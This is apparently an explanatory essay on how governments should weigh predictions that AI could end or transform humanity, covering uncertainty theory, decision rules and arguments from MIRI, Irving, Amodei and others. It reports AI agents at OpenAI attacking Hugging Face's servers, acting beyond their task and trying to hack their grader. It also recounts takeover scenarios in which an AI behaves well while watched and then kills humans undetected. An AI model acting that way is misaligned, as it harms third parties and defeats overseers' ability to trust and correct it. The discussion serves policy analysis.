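# How policymakers should handle predictions that a technology will end or transform human history

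## Why some predictions about technology cannot be given a reliable probability

Some people predict that a technology will kill everyone or remake civilisation. Today most of these predictions are about artificial intelligence (AI). A government that hears such a prediction has to decide whether to restrict the technology, prepare for harm or leave developers alone, but there is no accepted method for working out how likely the prediction is to come true.

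One of these predictions became world news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act according to human goals), replied that Coxon was right and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He is concerned about later systems that might improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

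In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, Ahmed (2026) asked Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, about Coxon's claim, by which time the post had 175 million views. Narayan answered that governments have to take such warnings seriously, that testing AI models is no longer enough and that countries must strengthen their defences. He also said that he was much more focused on present risks such as cyberattacks, and that getting from those to an existential threat takes some severe leaps of logic. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, in a week when AI company staff, American lawmakers and the European Union were all calling for limits. Neither man's answer depends on the figure being 10%, and Narayan's would apply equally well at 1% or 50%,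 so it is fair to ask what a minister should do with the number.

### What the warning claims

A warning like Coxon's can contain three claims: that a technology could end humanity, that it will transform society, and that one or the other will happen by a certain date. People often accept or reject all three together, although each needs different evidence.

Showing that AI could kill everyone requires a mechanism. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives the two that experts usually describe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A critic can challenge a mechanism by finding a step that fails, but the absence of an obvious gap does not establish how likely the mechanism is. The same month that article was published, Bill Gates said that AI in the wrong hands was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths. He was claiming that this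 was possible, and he gave no odds or date.

Policymakers can at least compare the claim that AI will transform society with the record of earlier technologies, though that record offers mixed guidance. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, notes that gradual improvements in combustion engines and computer hardware were fairly easy to foresee, but the social effects of the telephone and the internet were not. A minister can expect AI to transform society as those technologies did and still think extinction far-fetched. For most policy on jobs or schools, policymakers need only expect change.

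The dates in predictions are easy to misreport. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade and Hubinger about the next ten years, but Ahmed's report attributes the longer period to Coxon while also quoting the post that gives the shorter one. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over the four years to 2030 it is about 2.5% a year. A defence that takes eight years to build would be of some use if the danger were spread over ten years, but would be too late for a danger that arrived by 2030.

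### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

AI researchers call a figure like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The lowest estimate Scribner collected is 10% to 20%, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the highest is 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI scientist, gives no figure and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a loss of human control. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

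The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain why some predictions about technology cannot be given a reliable probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Anyone can calculate the odds on a die from its shape, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how often similar houses have burned. Knight's example of the unmeasurable kind was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer estimates how the investment will turn out, then estimates how far to trust that first estimate. The second estimate can be written as a fraction, like the odds on a die, but there is no group of sufficiently similar decisions from which to derive it.

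Hubinger's 10% is a number of this type, but it is not worthless. Knight thought that people constantly have to act on such estimates, and that they reasonably give more weight to estimates from someone whose judgement has proved good before. But nobody has a record like that in predicting human extinction.

John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, arguing that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, for example, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. Another of his examples was an English lawsuit brought by a woman who had reached the last 50 in a beauty contest with 12 prizes, then lost her chance to compete through the organiser's fault. The organiser's lawyers argued that nobody could calculate the value of her chance because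 so much depended on one judge's taste. The court awarded damages anyway. Keynes agreed that justice required a payment, but he saw that the court could reach a figure only by ignoring part of the evidence. Similarly, a minister can adopt a p(doom) in order to make a decision without having discovered the true probability.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) replied that in such cases a probability may well have a numerical value that our insight is too limited to find. Later economists often dropped the distinction between risk and uncertainty. John Kay, who wrote *Radical Uncertainty* with Mervyn King, argues in a policy note for SUERF, a European network of financial researchers, that this led to confusion and policy errors.

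Policy analysts now use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the full range of outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel trace the term to a 2003 work by Lempert and colleagues. Experts disagree about probabilities in their p(doom) estimates, for example. The Channel Tunnel is an example of a faulty model. Most of the studies behind it left out competition from low-cost airlines, and twenty years after opening, the tunnel still had fewer passengers than the forecasters had promised.

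It is harder to notice when a forecast leaves out a possible outcome. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have failed them, because they had not considered that the demand might be for laptops and games consoles. Nordström argues that not knowing which outcomes are possible is a different problem from not knowing their odds, and that gathering more facts does not necessarily solve it. She was writing about ordinary uses of AI in public services, where officials can at least watch what happens and adjust, so the problem is greater for systems that nobody has built yet.

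Lempert (2025), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that under deep uncertainty, methods that start from a prediction can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He is not a neutral judge, since he has spent much of his career on methods that do not. Still, the p(doom) debate is an example of the problem he describes, because officials are asked to choose between 10% and 99.99% before they have discussed any policy.

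### What makes the decision hard

Governments often act on poor information, but extinction claims add further difficulties, beginning with the lack of past cases. Forecasters like to start from a reference class, a set of past cases that gives them a starting probability. No technology has wiped out humanity, so every reference class gives a count of zero for this outcome. That zero is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

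These forecasts are also nearly impossible to check, because there is only one trial. An insurer can misjudge a single house and still be accurate on average across ten thousand, but forecasts of human extinction cannot be averaged in this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, tests forecasters by fixing a precise outcome and a deadline, then waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the forecast is the death of all humans. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.5%. If humanity survives, the first adviser will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.5%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

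Extinction is also irreversible. With most dangerous technologies, governments learn from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the fault and regulators change the rules. Nobody could do this after an accident that caused human extinction. Governments that wait for clearer signs of danger may therefore act too late, but if they act early they have to rely on weak evidence.

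The lack of a reliable probability matters mainly because precautions can do harm. Trump has warned that controlling the pace of American research would give China a significant advantage, and Narayan, though concerned about defences, told Ahmed that he also expects AI to create jobs. A government that halted a useful technology because of a false alarm would do harm, much of it hard to see because nobody can point to the medicine or company that was never created. Harford adds that people preoccupied with AI may stop worrying about nuclear war or the next pandemic.

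### One decision under three rules

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a minister's choice of policy can depend on the decision method. The minister can allow unrestricted development, require safeguards or order a halt. The technology may turn out to be harmless (future A), do serious damage from which society recovers (B) or cause a catastrophe (C). Higher scores are better. The halt scores badly in future C because some developers may evade it. To calculate the expected values, the minister assumes probabilities of 90% for A, 9% for B and 1% for C.

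| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted development | 10 | −10 | −100 | **7.1** | −100 | 65 |
| Safeguards | 8 | 2 | −40 | 6.98 | −40 | **5** |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −35 | −0.35 | **−35** | 10 |

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For unrestricted development, that is (0.9 × 10) − (0.09 × 10) − (0.01 × 100) = 7.1. The expected value is 6.98 for safeguards and −0.35 for the halt, so a minister who maximises expected value allows unrestricted development.

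Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The worst scores for the three options are −100, −40 and −35. The halt has the score of −35, so a minister who follows maximin orders the halt.

Minimax regret also requires no probabilities. Regret is the shortfall between an option's score and the best score available in the same future, and the rule picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the catastrophe comes, the best available score is the halt's −35, so unrestricted development falls short by 65 and safeguards by 5. If the technology proves harmless, the halt falls short by 10 and safeguards by 2. Safeguards never fall short by more than 5, so a minister who follows this rule requires them.

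So three ministers using the same table adopt three different policies without making any arithmetic errors.

A small change in the probability of catastrophe can also change which policy has the highest expected value. If B stays at 9% and the probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to just over 1.2%, safeguards have a higher expected value than unrestricted development. Above about 57%, the halt has the highest expected value. Real estimates fall in all three ranges. AI forecasters in a project that Harford describes give less than 0.5% to AI killing about a billion people by 2030, which would favour unrestricted development. Hinton's 10% to 20% would favour safeguards, and Yampolskiy's near-certainty would favour the halt. These people are not all estimating the same disaster, but a minister who had already chosen one of the three policies could find an estimate to justify it.

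Decision rules that ignore probabilities still rely on guesswork, because the scores are guesses too, and there is no agreed way to score the end of humanity. If a halt were a little harder to evade and scored −25 in the catastrophe, minimax regret would favour the halt over safeguards. If it were easier to evade and scored −45, maximin would favour safeguards over the halt. Expected value is also sensitive to the scores. Scoring an unrestricted catastrophe at −120 instead of −100 is enough to make safeguards the better choice, even with its probability left at 1%.

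There are four main views on what a government should do when a prediction has no reliable probability. Some people would use rough probabilities anyway, because every policy relies on a judgement of how likely the danger is. Others would guard against the worst outcome first, at least where the harm is irreversible. Many policy analysts prefer measures that work reasonably well across many possible futures, so that less depends on guessing which one will occur. A fourth group would restrict a technology only on evidence of harm, and meanwhile build resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from shocks.

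## What the people making these predictions argue

A minister who hears 10% from one researcher and 99.99% from another cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts or reason differently. The arguments behind the numbers are more useful because a critic can examine each step. These arguments differ a good deal, even among people who expect disaster, some of whom want to stop AI development while others run the companies doing it.

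### Aims that nobody chose

The most detailed argument for extinction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads. They presented it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI's *The Problem*, which came out the same year, covers similar ground more briefly. The argument has five premises:

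1. AI progress will not stop at human level, so machines that match people at everything will soon give way to machines that far surpass them.
2. A machine that capable will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it.
3. Developers using present methods cannot make sure that those goals are the ones they want.
4. With almost any other goal, the machine will do better by taking resources that humans need and stopping them from interfering.
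5. It will be capable enough to succeed.

MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Its research leaders put the probability above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

MIRI supports the first premise by citing AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine as wanting something, they mean only that it behaves like Stockfish, a chess program that protects its queen and changes its plans when an opponent gets in the way. The second premise therefore does not require AI to have feelings.

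The third premise is based on how companies build AI. Engineers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children, and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. They argue that training could likewise give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only in conditions similar to those it was trained in.

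MIRI illustrates the fourth premise by comparing humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without hating it. For the fifth, it asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so do about two hundred years of work in a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan carefully and rely on simulations, as the designers of space probes do.

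The argument depends most on the third premise. Engineers often make unreliable technology safe by trial and error, so MIRI has to explain why AI developers could not do the same. MIRI argues that testing a system with no chance of taking over reveals little about what it would do if it had one, just as a person who wants power can behave well while others are watching. The first real test of a superintelligence would come when it was able to take over, and if it failed, developers might not get another chance.

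Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objects that it gives no clear reason for drawing a sharp line between AI weak enough to study safely and AI that could kill everyone. If ability rises in small steps, developers may be able to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus also points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check the results and change the tests.

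The review's other two questions are whether a hostile AI would succeed and what people would do before one existed. Companies could guard their models' weights more closely and use cheap AI systems to monitor the powerful ones. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by the time a superintelligence appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude humans. In a three-chapter story in their book, an AI called Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and no one suspects the AI. Kraus finds this implausible because people would probably become more suspicious of AI as it became more powerful.

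Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In July, agents at OpenAI attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the company did not begin to admit it until the end of July. The attacks fit the third premise, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for them. But outsiders found out, and within weeks politicians were calling for limits on AI, which is closer to what Kraus expected than to the story of Sable.

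*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of the book, traces the book's basic story to blogs and mailing lists from 2005 to 2008, long before today's AI models existed. Today's models can therefore be used to test the theory, though its age does not make it wrong. The theory would look weaker if methods for controlling AI kept working through several generations of more capable models, especially when those models had real opportunities to misbehave. MIRI would give this limited weight, since none of those models would have had the chance to take over the world. Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, has called the case for doom unfalsifiable, in an essay that another writer reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The argument as a whole can be falsified, because a long plateau in AI ability at human level would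 refute its first premise. The criticism is fairer when applied to the claim that good behaviour in weaker systems is no guide to how stronger ones will behave.

### Irving's even odds

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to show that experts have not settled some of the most basic disputes about AI safety, and he expects these disputes to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. He concludes that governments have to act despite the uncertainty and should pause AI development now.

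Irving also argues, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of his essay, that a superintelligent AI would need only four types of skill to kill everyone: hacking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act on its behalf, concealing its reasoning, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He thinks AI companies already train their models to have very similar skills.

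Irving discussed the separate question of whether AI would use the skills in this way with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. In that interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026), he accepts that the companies' plans for keeping AI under control might work, but thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects what he calls a phase shift when models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, models will increasingly produce the feedback that trains their successors. MIRI sees the same weakness, and expects training based on human ratings to break down once people cannot understand the work they are rating. Irving is less sure that the problem is insoluble. In their August 2026 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions could not align superintelligence,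 and gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Unresolved disputes do not by themselves make the odds even. Assuming they do resembles what Keynes called the principle of indifference, under which people give every outcome the same probability if they have no reason to favour any. He criticised the principle because the probabilities depend on how someone lists the outcomes. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets 50%. But if survival is split into survival under human control and survival under AI control, extinction gets only a third. MIRI makes a similar point about people who think they have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because they will either win or lose. It is warning optimists not to assume that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones, but the warning applies equally to anyone who gets to 50% from ignorance alone.

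The estimated probability of extinction also depends on how the answers to the open questions combine. Suppose someone has no idea how to answer any of Kraus's three questions, gives each a 50% chance of a bad answer and treats them as independent. The same ignorance leads to a 12.5% probability of extinction if extinction requires all three answers to be bad, and 87.5% if survival requires all three to be good.

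Irving's figure makes more sense as a judgement that the arguments for and against disaster are about equally strong. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023, which conveys the uncertainty better than a single number. Most of Irving's reasoning would still hold at 10%, because that chance of extinction is also a reason not to wait for agreement. The call for a pause needs more support, since it depends on what would be lost by pausing and whether developers would comply. With the invented scores in the minister's table, safeguards would still score better than a halt even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%.

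Experiments could make Irving's phase shift look less dangerous. Researchers can ask people to judge answers they lack the expertise to check alone, with help from AI systems, and compare their judgements with answers that experts already know. If people still judged accurately as the gap in ability widened, that would count against his estimate, though it would not show what happens when the models are more capable than any expert.

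### Amodei's trends

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his warnings on the speed of AI progress. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, starts from scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power. Amodei argues that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws, and that if they hold for another year or two, they will probably lead to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects this to bring dangers as well as benefits, at a pace that legislators will struggle to match.

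Amodei thinks the first of these dangers has already arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that advanced AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He believes that biological risks may come soon, and that AI acting against human wishes may follow shortly after. He says that in 2023 and 2024 it was too early to know what form the risks would take, so Anthropic asked mainly for transparency laws. It now wants mandatory testing, with government power to block unsafe models, similar to aircraft regulation. He would save stricter measures for a time when AI is more like nuclear material than like aeroplanes.

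By September, Amodei (2026) was more worried. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

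This argument allows for several routes to disaster, so showing that one is unlikely leaves the others open. Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and he discusses such risks at length in another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. If there were three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. But mass unemployment or a broken internet would be terrible without coming close to human extinction, so evidence for those dangers is weaker evidence for Coxon's warning.

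The rise in ability is the best-documented part of Amodei's case, and the weak point is the step from ability to disaster. Scaling laws do not measure how fast safeguards improve or how often models misbehave. His botnet forecast concerns agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack but similarly misaligned, so it assumes that behaviour will not improve along with ability. A steady fall in the number of serious incidents as models became more powerful would count against the forecast, as would a slowdown in the rise in ability. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, when his 12 months run out, that will be some evidence against him, although he could fairly answer that precautions had prevented it.

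Scribner reports that Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices by developers and governments could make the risks very small. The two positions are compatible if his estimate assumes the choices he expects people to make. A minister considering a policy would then need two estimates, one of the chance of catastrophe with the policy and one of the chance without it.

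His view of those choices leads him to a different policy from Irving's. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

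### A century of progress in a decade

Some researchers expect AI to transform the world even if it does not kill anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. They expect decades of discoveries to arrive in years or even months once AI can do the work of human researchers.

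In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an intelligence explosion would bring a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, which they call grand challenges. Governments might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, a small group using AI to seize power, competition for resources in space and the question of whether digital beings have rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some of these problems will come before there is an aligned superintelligence to help, and that others can only be solved in advance. An agreement to share power, for example, is feasible only before the intelligence explosion. They therefore reject the "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything or succeeds and lets AI solve its other problems. The paper recommends steps that governments could take now, such as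 spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

The prediction of a century of progress in a decade depends on whether a shortage of research labour is holding technology back. It implies a tenfold speed-up, which is impossible, however good the AI is, if more than a tenth of the time that progress takes is spent on things AI cannot speed up, such as building factories or waiting for patients to respond to a drug. Suppose these things take up a fifth of the time and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster. A century of progress would then take about 21 years. That would still be extraordinary, but it would give governments about twice as long to adapt.

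Other people who expect rapid change recognise that some steps will be hard to speed up. MIRI notes that a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store. Amodei points out that American or European approval of a new drug typically takes seven to eight years, and he wants reforms so that this process does not hold up AI's discoveries. The most informative evidence would come from fields that depend on physical work. Mathematics and software need few experiments, so rapid progress there does not show that medicine or energy will move at the same speed. If AI did most of the research in medicine and energy for several years and new treatments or power plants still arrived no faster than before, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

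### Alarm among experts

Many people who have not followed these arguments are worried because the experts are. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside reducing risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement did not estimate how likely extinction is or explain how AI might cause it, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 99% could both sign it.

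One argument is that the people who know most about AI are alarmed, so others should be too. It assumes that knowing how to build AI helps someone judge how likely it is to kill everyone. Gold (2026) disputes this in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that people mistake a percentage from a senior Anthropic researcher for an expert estimate, when nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Experts also disagree with each other, and LeCun is far less worried than Hinton.

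Hinton's estimates have varied. MIRI quotes him recommending a 10% chance within 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, but also saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. By August 2026 his estimate was 10% to 20%. He calls such numbers wild guesses, and ministers should probably treat them that way. Ministers also should not treat safety researchers' estimates as independent of one another, because people who already fear AI are more likely to choose that career and they often read the same arguments.

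Experts are more reliable on matters they can observe. According to Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. As head of alignment research, he is well placed to know whether the company has a plan, even if he cannot know the probability of extinction. OpenAI similarly acknowledged in July 2023 that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. It announced a team to work on the problem at the same time, but disbanded it ten months later. A government can respond to such statements by asking each company for its plan and having outside specialists examine it. A plan that persuaded the specialists would be evidence against the warnings.

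### How a newcomer weighs the arguments

In a blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he used to worry more about climate change than about AI. He then joined an advisory panel for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Jacob Tsimerman set up the institute after winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety.

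He divides the debate into three layers: the objections that occur to people straight away, the usual replies, and the replies to those replies. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. MIRI's answer is that the chess engine Stockfish plays to win without any desires in the human sense. He now puts the objections he was making at that time in the first layer.

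Gowers found the book by Yudkowsky and Soares better than he had expected. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and asks only that people who dismiss the risk learn the standard replies to their objections and find answers to them. This is good advice for a minister's staff, though a well-known reply can still be wrong. Kraus, for example, found several of the replies in the book's online supplement unconvincing.

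He also admits that he avoided the subject because he feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have to do something about it. He wondered how he could otherwise face his young grandson. People can therefore have personal reasons to dismiss a warning as well as to give one. His case for taking part holds even if extinction is unlikely. If mathematicians could lower its probability by 0.1%, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. But nobody has measured the effect of mathematics on the chance of extinction, so it is hard to know whether they could lower it.

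### What forecasters gain

Harford says people make predictions for reasons besides describing the future, including small talk, attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy. The method did not work especially well, but Babson advertised its successes heavily and became known for them.

Harford also takes a story from *Prophecy* (2026), a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. King Louis XI of France had an astrologer who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Louis suspected that the man was either a murderer or a genuine prophet and decided to have him executed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. This saved him, because Louis could not test the prediction without risking his own life. Governments similarly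 cannot test warnings about extinction without taking a risk, which gives a dishonest forecaster some protection, though an honest one may still be right.

Today, the most obvious target of this criticism is Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Warnings about the power of AI could help it attract investors, and regulation could hurt its smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. But Mechanize has the opposite incentive, because it would suffer if governments accepted the case for doom, and Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company before issuing a warning.

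Policymakers can allow for motives by asking whether the person would have given the same warning if the danger were not real. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger. A company chief with something to gain might give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Hearing that warning should raise the minister's estimate only to about 11%. If an engineer with nothing to gain would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, the engineer's warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 33%. As this invented example illustrates, a self-interested warning can provide almost no evidence of danger without being evidence against it.

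Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity no later than 2010. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky also put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%. The failed nanotechnology prediction is a good reason to distrust his confidence, including in that figure. But as Shariatmadari points out, someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right.

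Motives matter most when a claim depends on trust, as Hubinger's 10% does. A critic can assess MIRI's claim that developers cannot make superintelligence safe by trial and error without knowing anything about Yudkowsky, so his motives matter much less. Evidence from someone with no stake in the outcome is better still. Amodei has a commercial interest in how people interpret the Hugging Face attack, but METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated it, and ministers can read its findings.

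## The case for using probabilities anyway

A minister who refuses to put a number on the chance of extinction still has to allow the technology, regulate it or stop it. People who favour using probabilities argue that each of these choices involves a judgement about how likely the danger is, and that officials will make that judgement better if they write it down.

### Probability as a degree of belief

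The argument draws on a theory that Frank Ramsey set out in 1926. Keynes had treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Ramsey said that he could not detect any such relation, and that other people disagreed about what it was. He proposed that a probability is one person's degree of belief, which others can measure from how that person acts. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea precise by using bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, he defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If a bet pays £100 when it rains, someone equally willing to buy or sell it for £30 thinks the chance of rain is 30%.

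Beliefs of this kind still have to be consistent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's worst AI accident will happen in America, a 10% chance that it will happen in China, but only a 15% chance that it will happen in one or the other. A bookmaker could sell the official a £100 bet on each country for £10 and buy from the official a £100 bet on "either" for £15. The official has paid £20 and received £15, and any winnings will go back to the bookmaker, so the official loses £5 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose beliefs follow the laws of probability. But Yampolskiy's 99.99% and an estimate of one in a billion both follow those laws, so consistency does not help a minister choose between them.

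Bets are also a poor way to measure beliefs about the end of the world, because anyone who bet on it and won could not collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The American statistician Leonard Savage avoided this problem in 1954 by starting from preferences, as Ramsey had done. He proved that if people's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, they choose as if maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities.

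On this view, the minister in the earlier table who allows unrestricted development is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below about 1.2%, even if the minister says that nobody knows the odds. However, one decision is not enough to work out a probability, because it also depends on how the minister scores the outcomes. If the minister scored an unrestricted catastrophe at −50 instead of −100, allowing development would make sense up to a probability of about 6%. Critics of Savage's approach add that the same preferences can be described without probabilities, and a government whose departments disagree may not have consistent preferences. The implied probability is most useful as a question to put to the minister, who can at least say whether they believe the risk is below 1.2%.

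### Disagreements and records

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, made a more practical case in 2024 in response to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that governments cannot legitimately base policy on numbers this unreliable. She said that people make claims about the future anyway, using words such as "negligible" that others interpret in very different ways.

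In her example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of such an attack, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The second thinks the attack is 80% likely and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. They have found a disagreement that events could settle within their lifetimes.

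The example also contains a mistake. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, makes the chance of catastrophe at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's original estimate. Someone who had instead said "negligible" before the attack and "unlikely" after it could not have noticed the mistake.

Probabilities also let people check how accurate a forecaster has been. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 45% by 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and to 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Biden's phrase would have fitted either outcome, but anyone can score a dated percentage and compare it with the same forecaster's other predictions. A good record on wars or AI benchmarks may not make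 someone a better judge of extinction risk, however.

### When a rough estimate is enough

A government may not need a precise probability if it knows where the best policy changes. In the minister's table, keep the chance of recoverable damage at 9% and call the chance of catastrophe *c*. The chance that the technology is harmless is then 0.91 − *c*, and the expected values are:

- unrestricted development: 8.2 − 110*c*
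- safeguards: 7.46 − 48*c*
- halt: −35*c*

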